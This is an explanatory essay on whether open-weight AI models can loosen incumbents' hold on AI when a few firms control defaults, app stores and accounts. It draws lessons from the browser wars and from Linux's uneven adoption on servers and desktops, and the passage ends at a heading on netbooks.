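# Can open AI models check concentrated power when a few firms control distribution?

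## What open weights release, and what stays with the firms that reach users

Once trained, an AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let people use these closed models only through services they authorize. Meta made open weights famous with its Llama series, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since released the strongest open-weight models.

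Most people use AI models only through a distribution channel, such as an assistant that came with their phone, an app store, or a new button in an app they already use. A few incumbents, meaning firms that already control a large user base or a channel, run most of these channels. They can keep that control even when a model is free to copy, which makes it harder for open release to loosen the largest technology companies' hold on AI, as its supporters often hope it will.

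Open weights are also less than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires code and information about the training data as well as the parameters (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025), and many open-weight releases lack the code and data information. A programmer with source code can rewrite any line of it, but *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* (Slater and Masiello, 2023) points out that everyone who built on Meta's first LLaMA model inherited the choices Meta had made in training. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into seven components that its owner can open or close separately, and distribution to users is not among them: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions an operator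 gives a model), operational control and records, and the people who do the work.

### One request, from the phone and back

Suppose a driver gets a parking fine, holds down a button on their phone and asks how to appeal. The button opens whichever assistant the company behind the phone or its operating system has made the default. The driver could install a different one, but would normally have to use an app store, whose owner decides which apps to admit and on what terms.

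The assistant is an app that adds material to the driver's question before sending it to a model. It adds its owner's standing instructions and may add information from the driver's account, such as earlier conversations or a location. Because a model has no information about events after its training ended, the app may also search the web and add the current appeal rules. It then sends everything to a data centre, where specialised chips hold the weights in memory and compute the answer one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word, and companies bill usage by the token. Some companies run trained models on their own computers and sell access to the output, a business known as inference hosting. The app receives the answer, displays it and saves it in the driver's account.

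| Layer | Who usually decides | What an open release changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer that trained the model | Anyone can copy, alter and run them |
| Chips and hosting | Cloud companies and specialist hosts | More firms can offer the same model, if they own or rent the chips |
| App | The app's owner | The owner has one more model to choose from |
| Default setting | The maker of the phone, browser or operating system | Nothing directly |
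| App store | The store's owner | Nothing directly |
| Account and data | The firm that runs the account | Nothing directly |

People can bypass the firms that control distribution by running an open model themselves. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list the places where they can do this: a personal computer, a general cloud service, or a platform that specialises in hosting models. A driver with a good laptop and some patience could ask a local model about a fine without involving a phone maker. But turning published weights into a working service takes hardware, skilled staff and monitoring, and Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that only a small, if important, part of the market can manage it. Everyone else buys an assembled service in which the weights are one input.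 Even the developer sometimes lacks enough of the other inputs. Within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

### Who profits when the invention is easy to copy

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986), the economist David Teece examined a general version of this problem, which is why firms that invent something important so often earn little from it. The central example is the CAT scanner, described at length in a revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. EMI, a British company better known for records, developed the scanner from the research of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize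 in 1979, the same year that losses on the scanner pushed EMI into a rescue by another firm.

EMI had the better claim to the invention, but hospitals needed training, servicing and a supplier they trusted. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and met those needs. They could also take a scanner apart and see how it worked.

Two conditions produce this result. The first is that rivals can easily copy the invention, because patents are weak or the product reveals how it works. The second is that a few firms own specialised complementary assets. Complementary assets are the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, repair networks or a sales channel. If they are generic, the inventor can rent them from many suppliers, but if they are specialised and few firms own them, the owners can charge high prices. Teece argues that if copying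 is easy and one firm has a complete monopoly on a specialised asset, that firm could in principle collect all the profit. Distribution is often such an asset. In the personal-computer trade of the 1980s, manufacturers fought for shelf space at a few retailers, and one industry participant whom Teece quotes called the point of distribution "where the profit and the power are".

A developer that publishes its weights deliberately chooses the first condition. The outcome then depends on whether the remaining assets are easy to rent.

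In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj asked that question about generative AI and were pessimistic. They did not think patents or secrecy would keep new firms out for long, and their best evidence was the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access to the model, someone posted its weights on the forum 4chan. By the end of that year, close to 30 per cent of the large language models introduced by startups and academic groups were built on LLaMA or its direct descendants.

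Azoulay and colleagues still expected a concentrated industry because of six complementary assets: the computing environment, the capacity to serve a model to users, safety and governance work, benchmarks, training data, and data network effects (users' activity improves the model, which attracts more users). The cost of computing alone was a barrier to entry. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, with a retail value of around 10 billion dollars. Azoulay and colleagues count the browser as part of the capacity to serve users. A company that owns one could favour its own model by default, as browser owners already do with search engines, and use people's location and browsing history to improve the answers. In such an industry, new firms would build applications on other companies' models, much as app developers do on smartphones.

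The argument has weaknesses, some of them noted in the paper. Complementary assets lose value when technology changes, and cheaper ways of adapting models were already eroding the advantage of a huge computing budget. In structural biology, the assets barely mattered. The training data were mostly public and the users were scientists who could run a model themselves, so an academic model, RoseTTAFold, soon followed Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. The forecast of how few firms could train a strong model now looks too pessimistic, since several Chinese developers have joined the field and published their weights, but the points about serving and defaults do not depend on that number.

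Investors seem to share some of this reasoning. Taboga compared share prices around the release of Kimi K3. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, Chinese laboratories whose main business is their models, fell by 35.1 and 17.1 per cent. Alibaba lost 0.7 per cent and Tencent 1.3 per cent, while Xiaomi gained 3.9 per cent. All five release open-weight models, but Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can also make money from them through their own shops, phones, cloud services or messaging apps. Taboga treats the pattern as descriptive, because the same days brought company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The figures fit Teece's account but don't confirm it, since AI is also a smaller part of a conglomerate's business, so its share price would move less on any AI news.

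By the same logic, openness can help incumbents. A firm that controls a bottleneck gains when everything next to it gets cheaper, and a free model is a cheaper input for whoever owns the assistant button. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that the most open AI systems offer transparency (outsiders can examine them), reusability (others can put them to work) and extensibility (others can build on them), but that this does not by itself reduce the concentration of power, because data, labour, development frameworks and computing power remain unevenly held. In an earlier version, *Open (For Business)*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) also argue that some companies embrace openness to set development standards that others then follow, and to benefit from the unpaid work of outside contributors.

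Because the claim includes the words "by itself", only a case where openness shifted power without help from, say, a court order or a rich sponsor would count against it.

### The case for a cheap alternative

Market share may be the wrong measure, though, because an alternative that hardly anyone uses can still restrain a dominant seller if customers could quickly switch to it. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) presents the formal version of this idea, the theory of contestable markets. A market is perfectly contestable if a newcomer can enter with no disadvantage in cost or perceived quality, and can leave and recover whatever it spent on entering.

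Suppose an incumbent sells y units at price p, the total cost is C(y), and its profit, py − C(y), exceeds the normal return on capital. A newcomer with the same costs can sell y units at a slightly lower price, p − d, and its profit, (p − d)y − C(y), will still exceed a normal return if d is smaller than the incumbent's excess profit per unit. The incumbent can therefore keep entrants out only by giving up its excess profit. If there are two or more sellers, a newcomer can take all of one seller's customers plus a few of another's, and it gains on each extra unit whenever the price exceeds the cost of producing that unit. Price therefore falls to marginal cost, even with only two firms. A long record of no new entry may then be a sign of good behaviour by the incumbents.

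Baumol conceded that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. The theory's origins also call for caution. According to *William Baumol and Contestability*, Baumol developed it with economists working for the telephone monopoly AT&T, which also employed him as a consultant, and others later used it to justify deregulation and even defend monopolies.

In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the software writer Martin Alderson applies the idea to AI, comparing open models to generic drugs, which force the original maker to cut prices and move on to newer treatments. Dozens of hosts sell access to open models, generally for less than a tenth of what leading closed models cost per token, so if the big laboratories raised prices fivefold overnight, many customers would leave. Alderson admits that the theory assumes almost no unrecoverable costs, while training a leading model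 is very expensive. But a host that serves someone else's published weights never paid for the training, and it can stop renting chips. DeepSeek's R1 showed the effect in January 2025, when it cost $2.19 per million output tokens against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Any host could run R1, so the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge. The US industry also relies on this reasoning, and most of the country's AI laboratories signed an open letter in July 2026 warning against blanket restrictions on Chinese models.

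The threat works on customers who compare offers and can switch. Developers often can, but in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a two-period model to show how this weakens. A firm that adapts one supplier's model for its users gets better at adapting that particular model, which ties the firm to the supplier unless the experience carries over to a rival's model. The driver with the parking fine is in a different position, because someone who never opens the settings menu doesn't compare assistants, and rivals can't undercut the price of a default that is free.

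The threat also depends on new releases, because copies already in circulation remain available but become outdated. Meta has so far not released the weights of its newest models, Muse Spark. Azoulay and colleagues had warned of this kind of reversal when they placed their hopes for competition in one "rogue" giant. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently.

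### Power, and three ways to check it

These arguments are partly about different kinds of power. Baumol's newcomers threaten market power, which is the ability to keep prices high or terms poor without losing many customers. A second kind, the power to decide what people see, belongs to whoever sets the default and whoever shapes the model's answers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people shape the answers, since those who build on an open model can change what it will and will not say. In the parking example, however, the assistant's owner would make those changes. A third kind is the power to cut people off. The developer of a closed model can restrict or block access to it, but nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. An app store can still remove the app that runs them, and a host without enough chips has little to offer.

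Price, gatekeeping and exit each need a separate test. The price test is whether openness gave users or rivals lower prices or better terms, as when an open model cuts a small law firm's bill for summarising contracts. The gatekeeping test is whether openness changed who decides what most users see first. If a phone maker replaces the closed model behind its assistant button with an open one, its costs may fall, but the same company still chooses the assistant. The exit test is whether a dissatisfied user, developer or device maker can leave and keep what they need, including apps, data and contacts. A driver who can switch assistants only by losing two years of saved conversations has a partial exit.

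## Browsers from Netscape to Chromium

A web browser fetches and displays web pages, and its maker chooses the home page and search engine that people see first. Like an AI assistant, it is usually free, and most people get one with their computer or phone. In early 1996 more than 80 per cent of web use went through Netscape Navigator, made by a young Californian company. In early 2004 about 90 per cent went through Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and today about two thirds goes through Google's Chrome. Netscape published its code while Internet Explorer was displacing it, and Chrome runs on open code that Google took over from others.

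### How Microsoft took the channel

Microsoft never expected Internet Explorer to earn any revenue and promoted it to protect Windows. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people used it, and people bought Windows because it ran the most programs, so another operating system had little chance of competing. Navigator threatened Windows's position because it ran on many operating systems and offered programmers its own building blocks for software. If enough programs had relied on those building blocks, people could have left Windows and kept their programs. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 over its response to Navigator, and the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, issued findings of fact in November 1999.

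Jackson found that browsers reached new users far more efficiently through installation on new PCs and the software that internet providers gave to new subscribers than through any other channel.

Microsoft controlled the first channel through the Windows licence, which PC makers could not do without. Compaq, its biggest customer, began replacing the Internet Explorer icon on some home computers with one for an internet service that used Navigator. On 31 May 1996 Microsoft wrote that it would terminate Compaq's licence for Windows 95, and in June Compaq put the icon back. That spring Microsoft also began adding terms to its licences that barred PC makers from removing its icons, changing what happened when a customer first switched on the machine, or having another interface start automatically in place of the Windows desktop. Several PC makers had been using that first start to offer customers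 a choice of internet providers, many of which supplied Navigator.

Hewlett-Packard complained to Microsoft in March 1997 that the percentage of customers who registered their new computers had fallen from the mid-80s to the low 60s. It said it would have chosen another supplier if there had been one, but it complied with Microsoft's terms. Microsoft rewarded firms that cooperated, guaranteeing Compaq better Windows prices than any other PC maker, while Gateway, which kept shipping Navigator, paid more than its competitors. In January 1998, Microsoft counted sixty product lines from fifteen large PC makers, and four of those lines came with Navigator.

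Internet providers had more freedom, so Microsoft offered them incentives. Netscape charged them 15 to 20 dollars a copy. Microsoft gave them Internet Explorer free, with a kit for adding their own name and home page, and offered the largest ones a place in a sign-up list or folder on the Windows desktop. In return, they agreed to promote Internet Explorer and to limit other browsers, usually to 25 per cent of the copies they shipped. AOL, the largest, accepted a limit of 15 per cent. Microsoft also got Apple to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, after threatening to cancel the version of Office that Apple's customers depended on.

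Browser shares shifted quickly because the web was growing so fast. Navigator's share of use fell from above 80 per cent in January 1996 to 55 per cent in November 1997, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5 to 36 per cent. Few existing users had to switch browsers for this to happen. Navigator's installed base in the United States grew from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million at the end of 1998, but 57 per cent of people who first went online in the second half of 1997 started with Internet Explorer and 39 per cent with Navigator.

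Microsoft (1999) responded to the findings by arguing that consumers choose the best products. Jackson accepted that Internet Explorer had improved greatly and that its share was unlikely to have risen so far otherwise. By late 1996, an average user could see no significant difference between it and Netscape's browser. But Internet Explorer's share started climbing fast months before Microsoft released the first version to win many comparative reviews, and an internal Microsoft review called even that version "fundamentally not compelling".

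The appeals court removed Jackson from the case in 2001 for talking to reporters during the trial and threw out the order to break up Microsoft, but it left most of the findings standing. It ruled that Microsoft could lawfully give its browser away and stop PC makers from hiding the Windows desktop behind another interface. It ruled unlawful most of the other licence restrictions, the exclusive deals with internet providers and Apple, and the mixing of browser code into Windows files so that nobody could delete it safely. Microsoft had argued that Netscape could still reach people through other means, such as downloads and discs sent by post. The court answered that Microsoft had left its rivals some means of distribution but "did bar them from the cost-efficient ones".

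### Why publishing the code did not save Netscape

Netscape stopped charging for Navigator in January 1998 because it could not keep selling a browser while Microsoft gave one away. On 31 March it published the browser's source code through a new project called Mozilla, hoping that outside programmers would improve the browser faster than its own staff could.

By then Navigator had almost disappeared from new PCs, and releasing the source code did nothing to put it back. It was also a slow way to improve the browser. Netscape had to strip out components that belonged to other companies, and later in 1998 the developers decided to replace the browser's engine, the part that draws web pages, with a new one called Gecko. Mozilla 1.0 did not appear until June 2002. Even after AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998, it kept supplying Internet Explorer to its own subscribers, because its contract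 with Microsoft required this and because it valued its place on the Windows desktop.

Netscape also made mistakes, arguably including rewriting the engine, so the case can't show that a well-timed release of good code would have failed too. But Navigator's lead over Internet Explorer had already shrunk from about 75 percentage points to 19 by November 1997, before anyone outside the company had seen the code.

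### How much did distribution matter?

In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice* (2010), which first appeared in 2005, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin used statistics to compare how technical improvement and distribution on new PCs affected browser use. They analyzed how quickly people moved to the newest version of a browser and, separately, the shares of the competing brands. Distribution had the larger effect in both analyses.

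The result on versions is more surprising. People tended to get a newer version of the same browser when they got a new computer, even though it was normally better and free to download. Neither brand loyalty nor a hostile contract stood in the way, since the brand was the same and its maker wanted people to have the new version.

*Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice* (Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin, 2011), an unfinished follow-up, considers three possible reasons why people stay with a default: getting the alternative takes effort, the alternative seems no better, or they don't know it exists. It uses online surveys that the Georgia Institute of Technology ran between October 1995 and October 1998, with about 48,000 usable responses. The survey's server recorded which browser each person was using, so the researchers could check whether people were right about having the newest version.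 In the paper's model, people must learn that a new version is out before they can decide whether the improvement is worth the trouble of installing it.

Bresnahan and his co-authors concluded that lack of information mattered far more than the other two reasons. Their draft is marked as incomplete, and its main estimates cover only people using Internet Explorer on Windows, although 87 per cent of the respondents used Netscape. The respondents were also willing to fill in a long web survey in the 1990s, so they probably knew more about browsers than most people. If many of them had missed a free upgrade, the general public had probably missed more. Published source code would have reached even fewer people, because someone still had to turn it into a product and tell people about it.

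### Firefox gets through

AOL gave up on Netscape in 2003 and handed its code and 2 million dollars to a new non-profit, the Mozilla Foundation. On 9 November 2004 Mozilla released Firefox, a smaller and simpler browser built from that code. People downloaded it 100 million times in its first year, according to Statista's *Chrome Beats Firefox in Battle for No. 2*. Internet Explorer's share fell from 90.31 per cent in 2004 to 85.05 per cent at the end of 2005, according to ClickZ's *The Browser Wars of 2005*. In November 2008 Firefox's share passed 20 per cent and Internet Explorer's was down to 69.78 per cent, Fortune (2008) reported, using data from Net Applications, which sampled some 160 million visits to its clients' websites.

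Mozilla had no deals with PC makers to match Microsoft's, and its code had been open since 1998, so something else must have changed by 2004. One change was that Microsoft had largely stopped developing Internet Explorer after releasing version 6 in 2001, while security holes, pop-up advertisements and malicious software became everyday problems. Firefox blocked pop-ups and let people keep several pages open in tabs. People now had a noticeable reason to switch, unlike in 1997, when Netscape and Internet Explorer seemed alike and few people had one.

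Downloading had also become practical. Only 5 per cent of Netscape's installations came from downloads, though it is famous for spreading over the web, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank that credits faster connections with opening new distribution channels. Windows let people install any program without going through a store, so Microsoft could not refuse Firefox. Volunteers publicised the browser, and about 10,000 of them paid for a two-page advertisement in the *New York Times* in December 2004.

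The third thing that helped was open web standards, the published specifications for how pages should work. A new browser that follows them can display most of the web from its first day. Some banks and employers had built sites that worked only in Internet Explorer, but most developers had never stopped supporting other browsers. Jackson noted this in 1999 and credited it partly to Navigator's remaining users, so Netscape's failed product may have helped keep the web open for its successor.

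Mozilla still needed money, and most of it came from Google, which paid to be the default search engine in Firefox. In 2006 that deal supplied about 85 per cent of Mozilla's revenue of some 67 million dollars. Two years later Google launched its own browser, which became Firefox's main competitor. Mozilla tried to reduce its dependence on Google in 2014 by selling the default in the United States to Yahoo, but it ended that contract in 2017 and went back to Google. In 2025, when a US court was considering whether to forbid Google's payments for default positions, Mozilla's finance chief testified that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the organisation's revenue and that about 85 per cent of Firefox's revenue came from Google.

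Google's payments influenced Mozilla's most commercially important decision, where to send Firefox users' searches, because Mozilla could not afford to send them elsewhere. The payments did not give Google control over everything in Firefox. In 2019 Mozilla began blocking many advertising trackers by default, which probably displeased Google, the world's largest seller of online advertising. Because a search engine pays more for a browser with more users, Mozilla's income was also at risk whenever people left Firefox.

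### From KHTML to Chromium

People left mainly for Chrome, whose engine began as a volunteer project. In the late 1990s, programmers working on KDE, a free desktop for Linux, wrote an engine called KHTML for their own browser. Apple wanted a browser that didn't depend on Microsoft and chose KHTML because the code was compact and clean. In January 2003 it introduced Safari, which used a fork of KHTML (an independent version built from its open code) called WebKit. The KHTML licence required Apple to publish its changes, but KDE's programmers complained that Apple published them in large bundles they could hardly use. In 2005 Apple opened up the development of WebKit as well.

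Chrome used WebKit when it launched in September 2008, and Google worked on the engine with Apple for several years. In April 2013 Google forked WebKit to create Blink, saying that the way Chrome divided work among separate processes made the shared code too complicated. Blink is part of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.

Openness worked for Apple and Google as its supporters say it should. Each disagreed with the people running a project and took the code to develop its own version. But each could also pay hundreds of engineers and had its own way to reach users, Apple through its computers and phones and Google through its search page and later Android. KDE had neither advantage, and it eventually dropped KHTML.

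Chrome passed Firefox on desktop computers in 2011 and Internet Explorer in 2012, according to Statista. Statista attributes Chrome's lead on phones to its presence on hundreds of millions of Android devices. Its lead on desktops is harder to explain, because Windows came with Microsoft's browser. Chrome was fast and updated itself, and Google advertised it on the most visited page on the web and paid other software makers to include it in their installers. The study *The rise of Chrome* attributes the change to a probable mix of technical and marketing reasons.

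### Why rivals build on Google's engine

In December 2018 Microsoft announced that it would abandon its own engine and rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium. The new Edge came out in January 2020. Microsoft had the money to maintain an engine, but web developers tested their sites in Chrome first, and people blamed Edge when a site broke. Chromium gave Microsoft the behaviour developers already tested for, along with the thousands of extensions written for Chrome. Opera had made the same move in 2013, and Brave, Vivaldi and Samsung's browser use Chromium too.

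The AI browsers that started to appear in 2025, including Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and The Browser Company's Dia, also run on Chromium. They add an assistant that can read pages and carry out tasks on them. Their makers could start from an engine that already displayed nearly every website and concentrate on the assistant. Perplexity still offered Google 34.5 billion dollars for Chrome in August 2025. The purchase would have given it Chrome's users, which the free engine did not, though some observers took the bid for a publicity stunt.

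Anyone may propose changes to Chromium, and a few outside companies have the right to approve them, but Google did about 94 per cent of the work in 2024, by its own count. Ordinary improvements rarely show how much control this gives Google, because all the companies want them. Google's change to the rules for extensions is a better test, because some of them disliked it.

An extension, such as an ad blocker, is a small program that adds a feature to a browser. Under the old rules, a blocker could inspect every request a page made, such as for an image or a tracking script, and use its own code to decide whether to stop it. Manifest V3 changed the rules so that the blocker gives the browser a list of instructions in advance and the browser applies them. Google argued that this was faster and safer, because an extension no longer had to see everything a person did online. That argument has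 some force, and Apple had already introduced a similar system in Safari. Critics replied that fixed lists are limited in length and adapt less well when advertisers change their methods, and that a company that depends on advertising should not be the one to weaken blockers. Google raised the limits after the complaints but kept the design.

Google proposed the change in 2018, added it to Chrome in 2021 and switched off the older extensions during 2024 and 2025. One of them was uBlock Origin, an ad blocker with tens of millions of users, whose developer offered a reduced version for the new system. Microsoft adopted the new format for Edge. Vivaldi said it would support the old interface only as long as the code remained in Chromium. Brave promised to keep four of the older extensions working and had to host them itself because they were disappearing from Google's extension store. It also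 relied on its built-in ad blocker, which didn't need the interface. Mozilla, which has its own browser engine, kept the old interface.

All of these companies had the legal right to refuse. But when Google removes a feature from Chromium, a browser that wants to keep it must put it back and repair it as Chromium changes, for as long as both versions exist. A small company can do this for one feature, but the work grows with each further change it rejects.

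Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who has written about open source since the 1990s, argues that a market stays open when people can easily replace one component with another, and that the licence on any single component matters less. He draws this lesson from web servers, the programs that send pages out. Netscape and Microsoft were competing over these too in 1995, and both lost to Apache, an open-source server that stayed simple and let anyone add functions without asking permission. The comparison with browsers is limited because people who run servers choose their own software, so Apache didn't need a place on new PCs. But it explains why a change to extensions could matter so much while Chromium's licence stayed the same, because extensions were the part of the browser that outsiders could replace.

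### Current shares

The newest browser share figures count web traffic, not people. Expanded Ramblings (2026) gives worldwide shares for February 2026 from StatCounter, which measures visits to websites that use its software. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) and *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) use requests that passed through the network company Cloudflare from July to September 2026, excluding automated traffic.

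| Browser | Engine | Who steers the engine | StatCounter, February 2026 | Cloudflare, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Blink | Google | 68.98% | 68.60% |
| Safari | WebKit | Apple | 16.39% | 17.77% |
| Edge | Blink | Google | 5.46% | |
| Firefox | Gecko | Mozilla | 2.29% | 3.65% |
| Samsung Internet | Blink | Google | 2.01% | |

Chrome, Edge and Samsung's browser together give Blink a share of about 76 per cent. The true figure is a little different, because this sum leaves out smaller Chromium browsers and includes Chrome on iPhones, which has to use Apple's WebKit. AI browsers probably don't appear separately in these counts, since several Chromium browsers identify themselves to websites in the same way as Chrome.

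Firefox has 7.40 per cent of desktop requests and 0.66 per cent on phones, according to TechnologyChecker. It is open on both, but phone users already have Chrome or Safari. Preinstallation doesn't guarantee use, though. Edge comes with Windows, but its share of desktop use had fallen from 11.73 per cent to 10.37 per cent by October 2025, despite promotion and the addition of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* (2025). This fits the idea that defaults work best on people who don't know the alternatives, since nearly everyone with a Windows computer has heard of Chrome.

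### Price, gatekeeping and exit

Browsers became free in the 1990s because Microsoft could pay for one out of its Windows profits. Netscape released its source code after the price cut, so the release didn't cause it. The economist Benjamin Klein argues in *The Microsoft Case* that consumers benefited significantly from Microsoft's actions, which is hard to deny for people who got a decent free browser. Judge Jackson objected that Netscape lost the revenue it needed to develop new features, a loss that users couldn't see.

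Firefox could not undercut Internet Explorer, which was already free, but it pushed Microsoft to resume work on its browser and release Internet Explorer 7 in 2006, so even people who never tried Firefox benefited. Baumol's theory would predict roughly this much improvement from a credible rival. Chromium passes the price test most clearly, although companies get the savings first. Microsoft no longer pays for a separate engine, and a start-up can release a browser without building one.

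**Gatekeeping.** Netscape's release did not change who chose the first screen on a new PC. Firefox did change it for about a fifth of users by giving them a browser that Microsoft didn't control, though Google had paid to be its default search engine. Chromium lets Edge, Brave and Comet choose their own search engine and assistant, but Google still decides what users see first in Chrome, which has far more users. In September 2025 it began adding its Gemini assistant to Chrome for desktop users in the United States. Azoulay and colleagues had expected browser owners to favour their own models in this way. European regulators tried to change the first screen more directly by making Microsoft show users a menu of browsers.

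**Exit.** In 1997 people could download Navigator, but PC makers could not leave Microsoft, and that mattered more for the outcome. By 2004 people could switch from Internet Explorer in a few minutes and keep their bookmarks, unless a bank or employer required Internet Explorer. Leaving Chrome is even easier, since Edge and Firefox import bookmarks and passwords and Edge runs most of the same extensions. But people who want the full version of uBlock Origin are mostly limited to Firefox and Brave. Its developer can still publish it, but only for browsers that a small minority of people use.

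## Linux on servers and on desktops

Linux is an operating system, the software that starts a computer and lets other programs use its hardware. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, began writing its core, the kernel, in 1991. Thousands of volunteers and company programmers have extended it since. Anyone may copy and change the kernel, but a company that distributes an altered version has to publish its changes. Groups and companies combine the kernel with other free software into complete systems, called distributions, such as Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Android phones also use the kernel.

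Linux uses nearly the same code on servers, which answer requests from other computers, as on desktops and laptops. It has displaced almost everything else on servers but remains a small minority on desktops, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

### What the shares count

Anyone can install Linux without reporting it, so no one knows how many computers run it, and the published figures measure different things. The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. Linux ran on 498 of the 500 in June 2017 and on all 500 that November, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2017). The fastest machine on the November 2026 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses a Chinese version of Linux called Kylin OS, according to TOP500 (2026).

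W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of operating systems for websites* (2026) covers websites whose operating system W3Techs can identify, and groups Linux with other Unix-like systems. Microsoft's *From open source to agentic systems* (2026) gives Linux's share on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share is probably higher on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, because companies that already depend on Windows often choose Azure.

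StatCounter measures desktop use by counting page views on about 1.5 million websites, Valve by surveying a sample of users of its game store, Steam, and Mozilla by counting active Firefox users. Langner (2026) compared the three in *LinuxPULSE* and found that Linux's average share from September to November 2026 was between 3.7 and 6.7 per cent, depending on the source. Mozilla's figure is the highest, perhaps because most Linux distributions come with Firefox.

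StatCounter's estimate of Linux's desktop share is the most quoted and the least steady. It rose from 3.81 per cent in May 2026 to 8.76 per cent in August, then fell to 4.54 per cent in September. Pomeyrol (2026), in *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter*, found no clear explanation, though automated traffic is the most likely one. The news site Windows Latest (2026) checked Cloudflare's figures for North America that summer and found that filtering out bots cut Linux's share of desktop traffic from about 16 per cent to 4.7 per cent. Steam's survey avoids that problem but covers only people who play games. GaugeDB's *Steam Linux Market Share* (2026) tracks the survey's Linux share month by month.

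| Where | Linux's share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | 100% | Machines on the TOP500 list, November 2017 | OMG! Ubuntu |
| Microsoft's cloud | More than two thirds | Processor cores that customers rent, May 2026 | Microsoft |
| Websites | 92.0% | Sites on Linux or another Unix-like system, September 2026 | W3Techs |
| Desktops | 6.12% | Page views worldwide in StatCounter's data, November 2026 | Pomeyrol |
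| Desktops | 4.18% | Computers in Steam's survey, November 2026 | GaugeDB |
| Desktops | 6.7% | Active Firefox users, average for September to November 2026 | Langner |

### Why servers went over

In the 1990s many companies ran their important servers on versions of Unix that Sun, Hewlett-Packard and IBM sold with their own expensive hardware. Linux offered the same interfaces on cheap Intel machines, so programmers could adapt a Unix program with modest changes and administrators could keep using the commands they knew. Linux therefore took much of its early server share from Unix. Windows' share of websites fell later, from 32.8 per cent at the start of 2015 to 8.3 per cent in July 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of operating systems for websites* (2026).

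Defaults did not hold Linux back on servers. The person who orders a server normally chooses its operating system separately, and often erases whatever is on the disk. Such buyers also know the alternatives, unlike the home users of the 1990s who were unaware of free browser upgrades.

Commercial operating systems for supercomputers were commonly priced per node (each of the many computers that make up a supercomputer), so the savings from using Linux grew with each node. HPCwire (2013) counted this among the reasons for Linux's rise, since a laboratory that supports its own Linux faces the same licence terms however many nodes it adds. Engineers could also change the kernel to suit unusual hardware. The Linux Foundation's *20 Years of Top500 Data Show Linux's Role in Supercomputing Breakthroughs* dates the steep rise to the mid-2000s, when supercomputers were moving from large numbers of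 identical processors to more complicated mixtures.

IBM also backed Linux, saying in December 2000 that it would spend a billion dollars on it the following year. It could earn the money back on hardware and consulting, the complementary assets in Teece's account, while a free operating system weakened Sun and Microsoft. Openness clearly lowered prices for people who ran servers.

### Why desktops stayed with Windows

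Desktop PCs came with Windows, and for years Microsoft's licences made it costly for manufacturers to install anything else. In July 1994 the US Justice Department alleged that many PC makers paid Microsoft a royalty on every machine they shipped with a given type of processor, including machines without Microsoft software. A maker that installed a rival system therefore paid for two systems. In the 1993 fiscal year, these licences accounted for about 60 per cent of Microsoft's sales to PC makers of MS-DOS, the system on which Windows then ran. Microsoft agreed to end them, but Linux had only reached version 1.0 in March 1994 and had no desktop that an ordinary office could use.

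Other restrictions remained. In 1998 a small company called Be offered PC makers its operating system for free if they installed it alongside Windows. Hitachi did so, but its customers had to follow special instructions to start the second system. Be blamed Microsoft's licence terms and sued. Microsoft paid 23.25 million dollars in 2003 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

Even a PC maker with complete freedom would have faced a shortage of programs. Microsoft never sold its full Office package for Linux, and Adobe did not sell Photoshop for it. Free substitutes could open most Office files but sometimes spoiled the layout, and many organisations relied on specialist programs that existed only for Windows. Servers need fewer programs, and the main ones already ran on Unix.

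Linux also saved much less money on desktops than on servers. A large manufacturer paid perhaps 50 dollars for a copy of Windows that lasted for the life of the PC. An employer who switched to Linux would have lost more than that in the first few hours each employee spent learning it.

### Netbooks

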